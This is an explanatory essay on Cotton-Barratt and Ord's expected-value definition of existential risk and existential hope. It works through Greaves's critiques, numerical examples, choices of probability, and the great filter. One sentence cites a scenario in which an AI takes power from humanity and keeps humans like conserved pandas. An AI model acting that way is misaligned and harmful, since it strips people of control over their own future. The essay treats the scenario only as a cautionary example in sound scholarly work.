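# Cotton-Barratt and Ord's expected-value definition of existential risk and existential hope

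## What was wrong with defining existential risk by extinction or by lost potential?

An existential risk is a chance of an event that would ruin humanity's whole future. The usual example is an asteroid impact that kills everyone. Researchers also apply the term to disasters with survivors, such as a permanent collapse of civilisation or a world tyranny that nobody can overthrow. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks* (2002), and researchers have disagreed since then about exactly which events it covers.

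In January 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford examined two existing definitions of existential risk in a four-page technical report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. They found a flaw in each and proposed a third definition based on expected value.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord first distinguish an existential catastrophe, the terrible event itself, from an existential risk, the chance that such an event occurs. Defining existential risk therefore requires defining existential catastrophe. Writers in the field often confuse the two. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a 2020 post by Convergence Analysis, gives an example. In a paper on pandemics, Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that each pandemic arising from a certain kind of research has "only a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". Taken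 literally, this means that only one such pandemic in ten thousand carries any danger of extinction, which cannot be right, because any global pandemic carries at least a little. They presumably meant that one in ten thousand would end in extinction.

Expected value is the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability. Suppose humanity faces only two futures: a long and flourishing one, worth 100 units, and early extinction, worth 0. If the flourishing future has a probability of 80 per cent, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. This measures humanity's prospects before the outcome is known, so it changes with the probabilities. If the chance of flourishing fell to 40 per cent, the expected value would fall to 40, although both futures would still be possible.

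### Extinction as the dividing line

The simplest definition is based on extinction. In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's wording, a catastrophe is existential if it ends the existence of our descendants. They like this definition because extinction is a natural boundary, everyone understands it, and any sensible account has to include it.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published in the same month, criticized the looser and more common idea that existential risk means the end of *Homo sapiens*. Torres imagined natural selection turning humans, over millions of years, into a new species that is wiser, fitter and more altruistic. *Homo sapiens* would then be extinct, but the outcome seems desirable. Torres called this the Problem of Good Extinction. A definition that refers to our descendants avoids this problem, because the new species would descend from us.

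Another difficulty does apply to that definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (a 2023 working paper, published in *The Monist* in 2024), the philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will go extinct at some time whatever anyone does, if only because of the eventual heat death of the universe. If our last descendants die then, after as long a history as physics allows, no decision could have saved them, and it would be strange to call their extinction a catastrophe. Adding the word "premature" fixes this. The best extinction definition Greaves can construct is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Another merit of this definition is that an empty Earth is not a catastrophe if people have settled comfortably elsewhere.

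Cotton-Barratt and Ord raise a different objection, which adding a word to the definition will not answer. In their Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, with no chance of escape. The regime lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to prevent agriculture for decades, and no humans survive.

By the extinction definition, the existential catastrophe in Example A is the eruption. Yet the worst of the damage came thousands of years earlier, when the regime took over and shut off every way out. After that, something was bound to finish humanity off eventually, and if the volcano hadn't erupted, another disaster would have done so later. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore want to date the catastrophe to the takeover. The field now calls such an event lock-in, the entry into a state of the world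 that is extremely unlikely ever to end. The date matters in practice because protecting humanity's future in Example A would have required stopping the takeover, while anyone who reserved the word "catastrophe" for the extinction would have focused on the volcano.

Example A is invented, but Greaves lists other ways to lose most of the future without an early extinction. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level, with advanced civilisation never re-emerging. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without changing when humans go extinct. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, adds the case of an artificial intelligence that takes power from humanity, creates a future of almost no value, and conserves *Homo sapiens* much as people have conserved giant pandas.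 All of these outcomes seem about as bad as extinction, which is why specialists want one term that covers them and extinction.

Despite these problems, Cotton-Barratt and Ord did not drop the simple notion of extinction. They advise saying "extinction risk" when that is what the speaker means, because everyone understands the phrase, whereas "existential risk" is jargon. Convergence Analysis recommends the same. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of what might kill everyone and how likely it is, uses the two terms interchangeably after telling readers that it will discuss only existential risks related to extinction. This does little harm given the warning, but without it a reader could not tell whether an estimate of "existential risk" includes permanent tyrannies.

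### A regime with a slight chance of escape

The second definition in the 2015 report is Bostrom's, which is based on humanity's potential, meaning what it could still achieve. His 2002 version covered any outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Most people now quote the version in Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), which defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life prematurely or to cause "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Reviews and papers from 2025 and 2026 still give this as the definition, including ÓhÉigeartaigh and *Beyond Existential Risk*.

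Extinction is only one of four classes of existential risk in Bostrom's scheme. The other three depend on technological maturity, which means economic productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. Humanity might survive but never reach maturity, reach it in a way that is dismal and can't be fixed, or reach it with good prospects and then permanently ruin them. The definition is therefore broad enough to cover Example A. Cotton-Barratt and Ord agree that it correctly places the catastrophe at the rise of the regime, because that is when humanity permanently lost nearly all its potential.

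The problem is the word "permanent". In his 2002 paper, Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasts for a decade as an "endurable" disaster, because it would be extremely horrible but humanity could eventually recover. By this standard, a totalitarian regime is an existential catastrophe if it never ends, but not if it lasts ten years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord designed their Example B to fall between these cases. In it, a totalitarian regime takes control of the earth, and there is only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape.

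It seems wrong to deny that the takeover in Example B is an existential catastrophe just because escape remains possible and the loss may not be permanent. People have the same reasons to prevent this takeover as to prevent the inescapable one, and a slim hope of rescue hardly changes them. Torres raised a similar worry that, if the loss must be permanent, crippling a civilisation for millions or even billions of years would not count as an existential catastrophe if it then recovered.

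Suppose instead that we call the takeover an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, because it permanently destroys humanity's potential. If, against the odds, the regime falls after, say, three hundred years and humanity goes on to flourish, the destruction was not permanent, and we would have to withdraw the claim.

A defender of the definition could reply that it is too early to answer, a response that does not appear in the four-page paper. Greaves discusses a definition on which an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. On that approach, people living under a regime with a 1 per cent chance of overthrow should say that the takeover was *probably* an existential catastrophe, with a probability of about 99 per cent. They would also have had every reason to prevent it, since an existential risk is a chance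 of catastrophe and this chance was enormous. This removes most of what seemed wrong with answering "no", but nobody under the regime could be certain whether an existential catastrophe had already taken place. Greaves finds the approach reasonable, though unlike other writers' definitions. Example B therefore does not refute the definition, but it shows that anyone who uses "permanent" must choose between a verdict people can give at the time and one that depends on what happens later.

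Cotton-Barratt and Ord want to be able to judge whether an event is an existential catastrophe when it happens. They trace the difficulty to the assumption that humanity either has its potential or has lost it, and object that "potential isn't binary". The takeover in Example B greatly reduces humanity's potential but does not eliminate it. They wanted a quantity that can fall by degrees, and therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

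### How much potential is left?

Five years later, Toby Ord returned to the older vocabulary in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential, without mentioning expected value. He still accounted for cases like Example B. In the passages that Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord includes both complete destruction, such as extinction, and destruction that is "nearly complete", such as a permanent collapse that leaves room for very minor kinds of flourishing, or a disaster that leaves "some remote chance of recovery". He leaves the thresholds vague, requiring only that the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains. Convergence Analysis would rather include this in the definition itself, and suggests "the destruction of the vast majority" of potential.

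This answers the charge that potential is all or nothing. Potential, as Ord defines it, comes in amounts, and the takeover in Example B destroys nearly all of it. But the definition alone does not settle how much potential humanity has left if a regime leaves a 1 per cent chance of recovery. Ord writes that he made "a deliberate choice" not to define precisely how the set of possible futures determines our potential. Greaves works through three possible measures of potential, two of which Ord considers in an endnote.

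"Potential" could mean the value of the best future that is still possible. Potential in this sense can shrink but never grow, because a future that was impossible earlier cannot become possible later. In Greaves's example, staying home from a party may permanently rule out the future in which you spend your life with the soulmate you would have met there. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that drastically lowers the value of the best future humanity can still reach.

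The first problem with defining existential risk by lost potential is that the best possible future may always remain possible. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. If hardly anything ever becomes strictly impossible, then even extinction doesn't reduce humanity's potential.

Readers could dismiss the quantum fluctuations case as far-fetched, so Greaves adds a more realistic one, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world. Its structure and advanced technology make it highly likely to last until humanity goes extinct, but there is around a 1 per cent chance that someone will overthrow it. This is Example B with a stated probability of escape. If a flourishing future is again worth 100 units, the best possible future is worth 100 both before and after the takeover, since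 the people who overthrow the regime might go on to build it. Measured this way, humanity has lost no potential. Yet a 1 per cent chance of rescue is surely too small to stop the takeover from counting as an existential catastrophe, so Greaves rejects the measure.

The natural amendment is to count only "live" possibilities and ignore remote ones. Greaves replies that the difference between a live possibility and a bare one has to be a difference in probability, so a defender who makes this amendment has already started to weigh futures by their probability. A cut-off would also bring back the sharp boundary that caused the problem in Example B. If the cut-off were 2 per cent, a regime with a 1 per cent chance of being overthrown would destroy humanity's potential, while a regime with a 3 per cent chance would leave it intact.

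Another possible definition of potential is closer to the everyday sense of the word. A child's potential is roughly what the child could achieve with good sense and effort, regardless of what the child is likely to do. Humanity's potential might likewise be the expected value of the future if humanity takes the best course of action open to it. Greaves thinks this definition is unfruitful. Many of the scenarios that worry people, such as a lasting world dictatorship, are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. Assuming that humanity does the best it can rules those scenarios out.

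The strength of this objection depends on who counts as part of "humanity". If the dictators do, humanity's best course of action includes their resignation, so its potential stays high throughout the dictatorship and Greaves is right. A defender could answer that only the conduct of the dictators' subjects should count. Their best efforts give them a 1 per cent chance, so potential has collapsed, which is the right result. But this answer treats some people as external circumstances, and someone would have to decide which people to treat that way in each new scenario.

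The remaining option is to define potential as expected value. This gives the right answer in the escape-hatch case, where the other two measures fail. Suppose that life under the dictatorship is worth 0, that its overthrow would lead to the flourishing future, and that the chance of flourishing was 80 per cent before the takeover. Expected value then drops from 80 to 1, although the best future is still possible. Greaves concludes from the case that an event can be an existential catastrophe just because it shifts a lot of probability from much better futures to much worse ones. A measure of potential that ignores such shifts will miss some of the events the concept is meant to cover.

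If that is the right way to understand potential, definitions by lost potential and by lost expected value pick out the same events. Greaves concludes that the language of potential is fine in principle, but that using expected value in the official definition would be less confusing. She does not claim that her argument is conclusive, since "potential" is a flexible word and a fourth reading might account for the escape hatch without being equivalent to expected value. She uses expected value because orthodox decision theory does, but invites anyone who prefers another way of valuing uncertain prospects to substitute it.

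Defining existential risk by lost "potential" still requires assumptions about probabilities, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord remarked in 2015. The term "expected value" makes those assumptions explicit, so a critic can ask whose probabilities they are.

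## How does the expected-value definition work, and whose probabilities does it use?

In the Future of Humanity Institute's copy of the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction ...". Early readers seem to have seen a different wording. When Cotton-Barratt announced the report that January on the forum LessWrong, commenters quoted the definition as the loss of "most expected value". Their colleague Anders Sandberg quoted the same words in his blog post *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*. Several people are unlikely to have made the same mistake, so Cotton-Barratt and Ord probably changed the phrase after publication. They didn't note a change in the text, and the University of Oxford's repository, which dates the report to 1 January 2015, lists no second version.

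"Most" means more than half, whereas "a large fraction" leaves the number open. Greaves writes the threshold as α and suggests 90 per cent, though she thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. She accepts the vagueness because the concept of an existential catastrophe is vague in the same way. "Value" stands for whatever we care about and want in the world. The rest of the definition involves arithmetic and a choice of probabilities. Cotton-Barratt and Ord address that choice in one short sentence.

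### The regime in numbers

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give no figures for Example B, the regime with a slight chance of escape, so the figures here are illustrative. On the earlier scale, extinction is worth 0, flourishing is worth 100, and expected value before the takeover is 80. Life under the regime is again worth 0 and the chance of escape is 1 per cent, but this time escape only restores humanity's earlier prospects, worth 80, instead of leading straight to flourishing. Expected value after the takeover is therefore 0.01 × 80 = 0.8. Humanity has lost 79.2 out of 80, or 99 per cent, which meets both of Greaves's thresholds.

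People can reach this verdict on the day of the takeover. A later escape would raise expected value again, but the verdict would stand.

Suppose instead that the regime eventually closes the last way out. The remaining expected value drops from 0.8 to 0, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as a second existential catastrophe because it destroys everything that was left, even though that was only 1 per cent of the original value. Each loss is measured as a fraction of the expected value just before the event, so two existential catastrophes can differ enormously in size. Anyone deciding beforehand which of the two to prevent should care 99 times as much about the takeover. People already living under the regime can protect only the way out.

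The second verdict, though, depends on the value assigned to life under the regime. If that value is 5 instead of 0, the takeover still reduces expected value by 93 per cent, from 80 to 5.75. Closing the way out then reduces it by only 13 per cent, from 5.75 to 5, which hardly anyone would call a large fraction.

### How large is a large fraction?

Under any threshold, losses too small to qualify individually can add up to one that would. Six setbacks that each remove 30 per cent of the remaining expected value would together reduce it from 80 to 9.4, a loss of 88 per cent, but with a threshold of half, none of them is an existential catastrophe. We could describe the six as a single long decline, which would qualify, but Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer no rule for deciding when several events count as one.

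A loss can also be too small to qualify and still matter more than an existential risk. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives the example of governments deciding whether to form a strong world government. This would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 per cent to 0, but also make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If a surviving civilisation is worth 100, refusing gives an expected value of 99 and accepting gives 95. Someone who counted only existential catastrophes would accept. The paper quotes Bostrom, who wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when the likely scenarios fall fairly sharply into very good ones and very bad ones, and less useful when they vary continuously. Expected value does put the 5 per cent and the 1 per cent on the same scale, but the definition's threshold excludes the smaller losses.

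One commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report worried, conversely, that the definition covers too much. If a small chance of something enormously good makes up most of the expected value, then losing that chance is an existential catastrophe, even if the good outcome would probably never have happened. For example, if there is a 1 per cent chance of a future worth 10,000 and otherwise a future worth 50, the expected value is 149.5. It falls by about two thirds, to 50, if the better future becomes impossible and the modest one certain. Someone replying in the same thread accepted this result and pointed out that Bostrom's concern is similar, since a small chance of settling the galaxy may account for much of the value at stake. Being stuck on Earth permanently would then be a catastrophe even if billions of people went on living good lives there. Whether that sounds right probably depends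 on how much one trusts expected value when the probabilities are small and the possible gains are huge.

The definition also counts creating a large enough risk as a catastrophe. Suppose survival is worth 100 and a new weapon raises the risk of extinction from 10 to 80 per cent. Expected value drops from 90 to 20, a loss of 78 per cent, before anyone has fired the weapon. If losing half of expected value is the threshold for an existential catastrophe, creating this risk is one, even if humanity survives. When someone in the LessWrong discussion asked for a past existential catastrophe, a commenter suggested the eruption of the Toba supervolcano, which they said left about 1,000 breeding pairs of humans. Another commenter doubted that it had destroyed most of expected value. The reply was that expected value always concerns the future, and during the eruption there was a high probability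 that humanity had no future. The doubter agreed that this was true when judged from before the event.

### Where the scale starts

A fraction of expected value is meaningful only if the value scale has a zero point. A fall from 20 to 10 degrees Celsius halves the number, but in Fahrenheit the same fall is from 68 to 50. Greaves uses extinction as the zero point, defining the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This is a difference between two outcomes, so it doesn't matter where the underlying scale begins. She therefore adds "of the future of humanity" after "expected value" in the 2015 definition.

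Measuring value from the extinction baseline excludes value that doesn't depend on humans. For example, there might be happy aliens far away whose lives are worth 1,000 whatever humans do. If we counted them, human extinction would reduce the universe's value from 1,080 to 1,000, a loss of about 7 per cent, and would not qualify as an existential catastrophe. Measured from the extinction baseline, the value falls from 80 to 0, a loss of 100 per cent.

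The baseline fails if extinction is not bad. If the regime is so cruel that life under it is worth −5, the takeover lowers expected value to −4.15, a loss of 105 per cent, which correctly ranks it as worse than extinction. But humanity then has no positive expected value left to lose a fraction of, so the definition gives no sensible answer about later events. Greaves assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and accepts that anyone who disagrees will need a different benchmark.

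Sandberg raised a more technical problem. Expected value can be infinite or undefined if value has no upper limit and the chances of reaching very high levels shrink too slowly, and "most" of an undefined quantity has no meaning. He suggests comparing whole probability distributions instead. Under this approach, one prospect is worse than another if its chance of reaching each level of value is no higher, and for some levels is lower. This works even for distributions that have no average. But it only ranks prospects and doesn't measure how large a loss is, so something else would have to replace the threshold of "most".

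### Is bad news a catastrophe?

Suppose astronomers announce that a comet will almost certainly hit the Earth and kill everyone. If expected value depends on what people know, it collapses on the day of the announcement, even though the comet was already on its way and the astronomers have done no harm. A commenter on LessWrong put this case to Cotton-Barratt, arguing that if the definition included states of knowledge, the discovery itself would be a catastrophic event that we should avoid. Another commenter drew the absurd conclusion that we should keep expected value high by never looking into existential risks.

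Carlsmith made a similar point years later, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). If expected value is subjective, learning that the universe is much smaller than we thought can be an existential catastrophe, even though nothing in the universe has changed. He adds that we would need to specify how carefully the evaluator has thought. Otherwise "there is a 50 per cent chance that this is an existential catastrophe" is partly a statement about the speaker's current confidence, when it should be closer to a guess at what the speaker would conclude after, say, six months of reflection. Carlsmith does not pursue the matter further and uses a looser definition.

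Cotton-Barratt replied that he and Ord had specified objective probabilities so that such discoveries would not themselves be the catastrophes, but had deliberately made value subjective. When a commenter asked where objective probabilities come from, he said that he and Ord had not wanted to tie the definition to any one account of them. He personally thought something like an average over many hypothetical observers would do. The commenter found this no better, since it still relied on subjective guesses. Cotton-Barratt then suggested forgetting the word "objective" and imagining the probabilities of an external observer "who is well-informed but not perfectly informed".

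This works well for the comet. The observer has known about the comet and rated humanity's prospects as poor all along, so the announcement doesn't lower them. It may even raise them, as one commenter noticed, because people who know about a comet can try to deflect it. But the observer must not know everything. Someone who already knew how history would turn out would give the actual future a probability of 1, so expected value would never change and no event would count as a catastrophe.

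Which events qualify therefore depends on how much the observer knows, and Cotton-Barratt has not always assumed the same level of knowledge. In *Week 3*, a set of undated lecture notes on existential risk, Cotton-Barratt tells students that a probability here means what a reasonable observer would believe given the evidence, not how often something would happen if we ran the world many times. If "the evidence" is the evidence people actually have, a reasonable observer is as surprised by the comet as everyone else, and the objection applies again.

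### A dictatorship with a secret

Greaves separates two questions that the 2015 wording doesn't distinguish: which probabilities to use, and what it means for an event to "cause" a loss of expected value. She starts with evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given the evidence a particular evaluator has at a particular time.

The obvious idea is to watch these probabilities over time and look for a sudden drop in expected value. It fails in both directions. Human extinction produces no drop in the evaluator's expectations, because it kills the evaluator. Conversely, if a permanent dictatorship takes over and people learn only years later that it is permanent, the drop comes with the learning. Greaves concludes that we should take the probabilities as they stand and *suppose* that the event happens. An event C is then an existential catastrophe if

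E(V) − E(V if C) > α × [E(V) − E(V if X)]

Here E(V) is the expected value as things stand, E(V if C) is the expected value supposing C happens, and X is immediate, painless extinction. For the takeover in Example B, with α at 90 per cent, the left side is 80 − 0.8 = 79.2 and the right side is 0.9 × 80 = 72, so the takeover qualifies.

Greaves uses a case called "Secret lock-in" to test two ways of supposing that an event happens. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and people organise a resistance, hoping to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. Powerful AI technology has made the dictatorship permanent, but only its inner core knows this. Let D be the event that humanity finds out. Intuitively, the takeover was the catastrophe, and when D happens people only learn that it was permanent.

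To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that before D, humanity could be in any of 10,000 equally likely worlds. In 1,000 of them, the dictatorship is permanent and the future is worth 0. In the other 9,000, it is not permanent and the future is worth 60 on average, so the expected value is 54. The resistance finds convincing evidence of permanence in 500 of the 1,000 worlds where the dictatorship is permanent, and equally convincing but misleading evidence in 9 of the other 9,000.

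The first method, conditioning, keeps only the worlds in which D happens, in their old proportions. That leaves 509 worlds, 500 of them hopeless. Expected value falls from 54 to about 1, so D counts as an existential catastrophe.

Counterfactual imaging moves all the probability of each world without D to the worlds that might have resulted if D had happened there, and leaves everything before D unchanged. Finding evidence that a dictatorship is permanent does not make it permanent, so the 9,000 hopeful worlds stay hopeful, though nearly all of them now contain misleading evidence. The expected value stays at 54, so D is not a catastrophe.

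| | Before supposing D | Conditioning on D | Imaging on D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the dictatorship is permanent | 10% | 98% | 10% |
| Expected value | 54 | about 1 | 54 |

The example assumes that finding the evidence has no effects of its own. If misleading evidence led the resistance to give up a revolt that would have succeeded, imaging would correctly count the loss.

Greaves borrows the distinction from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. You can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing a small sum. A reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Taking only the closed box is good evidence that the large sum is there, but doesn't cause it to be there. Conditioning therefore favours taking one box, while imaging favours taking both. People who think taking one box is right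 may be less bothered by conditioning here.

Greaves thinks conditioning would be tolerable. Calling D a catastrophe need not lead anyone to waste resources on preventing it, because there is plausibly no way to make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. In the example above, if the resistance investigates, there is a 5 per cent chance of D, after which expected value is about 1, and a 95 per cent chance of finding no such evidence, after which it is about 57. The average is still 54, so refusing to investigate would not raise expected value. This also answers the commenter who feared that the definition recommends ignorance. Greaves would still prefer to be able to say that D is evidence of a catastrophe without being one, which imaging allows.

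Imaging on evidential probabilities has its own difficulty, which Greaves calls the "problem of old catastrophes". Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. In 2023 the evidence already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened changes nothing, and under the formula it is not an existential catastrophe. Greaves offers the reply that the verdict is relative to a time, and that the takeover was a catastrophe by the probabilities that held just before it. She also points out that philosophers of science face the same puzzle, since a fact scientists already know can't raise a theory's probability, even though it may obviously support the theory. Whatever solves that puzzle should work here too. The first reply seems good enough on its own, provided that we always know which earlier time to use.

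Another weakness of the method is that the same event can pass or fail depending on how we describe it. Let expected value be 80 before the takeover in "Secret lock-in". If we suppose only that a dictatorship takes over, and the evidence gives a 10 per cent chance that such a dictatorship is permanent, expected value falls to 54, a loss of about a third, which is too small to pass. If we suppose that a *permanent* dictatorship takes over, expected value falls to 0, which passes.

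### Chances that nobody needs to know

Objective chances avoid this because they don't depend on what anyone believes. The chance that a dictatorship is permanent can be close to 1 while nobody suspects it. Greaves can then return to the simple idea of tracking expected value over time. In "Secret lock-in", expected value collapses at the takeover, however anyone describes that event. The discovery years later has no effect because the chance of recovery was already as low as it could be.

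The chances cannot come from fundamental physics. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has a chance of 1 at every moment, so expected value never changes. Greaves looks instead to theories of larger-scale things. In the everyday sense, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads, whether or not its atoms obey deterministic laws. President Kennedy presumably also meant chance in this sense when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

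But chemistry, biology, psychology and the social sciences all describe the world at a larger scale than fundamental physics, and they may give different probabilities for the same event. A political scientist might give a dictatorship a fair chance of collapse, while an engineer who understood its surveillance machinery would give it none. Greaves sees two ways to keep the approach. One level of description may be the right one for this purpose, or an event may be an existential catastrophe only relative to a level of description. She finds both options plausible at first sight but doesn't develop either.

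She leans mildly towards evidential probabilities with imaging, because she thinks relativity to a level makes objective chances unhelpfully complicated. She allows that readers who worry more about old catastrophes might reasonably choose objective chances. Her own choice is also relative, to an evaluator and a time. It is closer to the 2015 report than the word "objective" suggests, since Cotton-Barratt's well-informed outsider is an evaluator with a certain body of evidence. In "Secret lock-in", one would still have to decide whether that outsider knows what the dictators know.

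## What are existential eucatastrophes and existential hope?

If people do escape from the regime in Example B, the expected value of the future rises from 0.8 back to 80. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an escape an existential eucatastrophe, which they define as an event that "causes there to be much more expected value after the event than before". Existential hope is the chance of such an event, just as existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe.

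"Much more" is as vague as "a large fraction". Greaves asks for an increase at least comparable to the existing expected value of humanity's future, which means roughly doubling it, though she notes that we could instead ask for an increase of many times the existing value. A gain that exactly reverses a loss is larger in percentage terms, because it is measured from a lower starting value. The takeover removed 99 per cent of expected value, and the escape adds 9,900 per cent to what was left, which restores the original value.

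The novelist J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" in *On Fairy Stories* for the sudden joyous "turn" that gives a fairy tale its happy ending. The Greek prefix *eu-* means "good", and "catastrophe" here has its classical sense of a sudden turn in a plot. In an introduction to the essay, also titled *On Fairy Stories*, the Tolkien scholar Verlyn Flieger explains that the turn has its full effect only if disaster was believable beforehand. Tolkien called the turn a grace "never to be counted on to recur". The 2015 definition leaves out the joy and the story but keeps some of the surprise, because a good event that everyone already expected can't make expected value jump.

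### Life, intelligence and the great filter

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the origin of life was probably an existential eucatastrophe, since it may have greatly increased the expected value of the planet's future. They suggest that multicellular life and intelligence may be further examples, to the extent that they were not inevitable. This condition matters because an event raises expected value less if it was already likely. Suppose a planet that never produces life is worth nothing. The origin of life then multiplies the planet's expected value by 1,000 if the chance of life was 1 in 1,000, but by only 1.11 if the chance was 90 per cent.

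More generally, they count passing any "great filter" as an existential eucatastrophe. The economist Robin Hanson introduced the term in *The Great Filter* (1998) to explain why the universe looks dead. He listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a civilisation that spreads across the universe, including self-reproducing molecules, simple and complex cells, sexual reproduction, multicellular life and tool-using animals with big brains. As far as we can see, nothing around any of the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed all nine. At least one step must therefore be extremely improbable, and Hanson calls whatever makes it so the great filter.

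If the improbable steps are behind us, humanity has already had its eucatastrophes. If one lies ahead, our prospects are poor, and getting past it would be a eucatastrophe. Hanson thinks evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the harder the remaining steps must be.

We can learn little about how hard a hard step was from how long it took. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to pick five locks by trial and error. The hardest would normally take 100 hours and the next hardest 10. In the rare cases where all five open within the hour, these two each take about 14 minutes on average. Likewise, a very improbable step could look much like a moderately improbable one in the fossil record.

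Scientists still disagree about whether there were any such steps. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there were none. They suggest that complex cells, animals and humans could evolve only once the Earth's surface became habitable for them, which took a long time but did not require great luck. They don't claim to have disproved the older view. But if they are right, much of the expected value was there from early on, and no single transition raised it by much.

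Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends two or three hard steps, but his candidates differ from Cotton-Barratt and Ord's examples. He doubts that we can call the origin of life unlikely, and he notes that complex multicellular life arose several times, although animals may be a special case. His stronger candidate is the evolution of bacteria that could split water and produce oxygen through photosynthesis. This happened only once, and complex organisms could not exist on the modern Earth without it. On his account, it would be a safer example of a past eucatastrophe.

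Greaves adds the industrial revolution to the past candidates. She suggests space settlement, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced artificial intelligence as future candidates.

### Why give good events a name?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord acknowledge that the advice to seek eucatastrophes is in some ways not new. Bostrom's definition compares humanity's future with the best it could reach, so it already counts missing a great opportunity as a catastrophe. They defend the new term because people think more naturally about events than about non-events. If life fails to arise on a planet where it might have, it is clearer to say that a eucatastrophe never happened than to describe a "catastrophe" that has no date and stretches over billions of years.

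Greaves's work suggests another reason to use expected value. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, it can never rise, so escaping a dictatorship can't count as a gain. Expected value can rise, so we can call the dictatorship's takeover an existential catastrophe and the escape a eucatastrophe. We can then say that people were right to accept almost any sacrifice to try to prevent the takeover, even though it turned out far less badly than they had reason to fear.

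### Is hope just risk described from the other side?

Greaves uses an abstract model to examine how the two ideas are related. Let S be some very good development, such as the settlement of space. The future is much better with S than without it, but even without S it is much better than extinction. For illustration, suppose the future is worth 100 with S and 10 without it, with extinction again at 0. If S has a probability of 30 per cent, expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 10 = 37. Now suppose we learn only whether S happens. If it does, expected value rises by 63, or 170 per cent. If it doesn't, expected value falls by 27, or 73 per cent.

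| Probability of S | Expected value | Gain if S happens | Loss if S does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5 | 590% | 31% |
| 30% | 37 | 170% | 73% |
| 95% | 95.5 | 5% | 90% |

Suppose a eucatastrophe at least doubles expected value, and a catastrophe removes at least half of it. If S has a 30 per cent chance of happening, S is a eucatastrophe and its absence is a catastrophe, so anyone who makes S more likely both increases existential hope and reduces existential risk. If the chance is 95 per cent, S is close to being the status quo and no longer counts as a eucatastrophe, though its absence is still a catastrophe. If the chance is 5 per cent, S is a eucatastrophe, but its absence is not a catastrophe.

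Each percentage point added to the probability of S raises expected value by 0.9 in all three rows, whether the result is labelled more hope or less risk. Someone choosing between projects should therefore ask how many percentage points each could add, and at what cost.

Greaves also points out that not everything that can be true or false is an event in the ordinary sense. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, but humanity never founding one isn't, so we might call the founding a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe. An event that made settlement much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe. This supports Cotton-Barratt and Ord's case for a separate word, but only as a convenient way to describe things.

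### Large gains have to be unlikely

The probability of a eucatastrophe of a given size also has an upper limit. Neither Cotton-Barratt and Ord nor Greaves derives this limit, but it follows from Markov's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, if we assume that no possible future is worse than extinction and that our probabilities are coherent.

Let V be today's expected value, and consider the expected values we might have at some given later date, still counting all value from today onwards. If our probabilities are coherent, the average of these, weighted by how likely each is today, must equal V. Otherwise we could predict which way our own estimate would move, and should already have moved it. Let p be the chance that expected value will by then have grown to at least k times V. Those cases contribute at least p × kV to the average, and the other cases can't contribute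 less than 0. So p × kV is at most V, which means that

p ≤ 1/k

Expected value therefore has at most a 50 per cent chance of doubling by the chosen date, and at most a 10 per cent chance of growing tenfold. For example, there is a 10 per cent chance of surviving a 90 per cent risk of extinction, and surviving it multiplies expected value by ten. Surviving a 10 per cent risk multiplies expected value by only 1.11, so surviving a moderate danger is not a eucatastrophe under the definition.

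The limit also affects when a eucatastrophe happens. Suppose the resistance in Example B finds an escape plan with a 60 per cent chance of success. Expected value rises from 0.8 to 48 when they find the plan, and then only to 80 if it succeeds. Most of the proportional gain therefore comes from finding the plan, and the chance of finding one so good can't have been more than 1 in 60 beforehand.

If some futures are worse than extinction, the limit no longer holds. If a future worth 110 and one worth −90 are equally likely, the expected value is 10, and it has a 50 per cent chance of rising to 110, eleven times as high.

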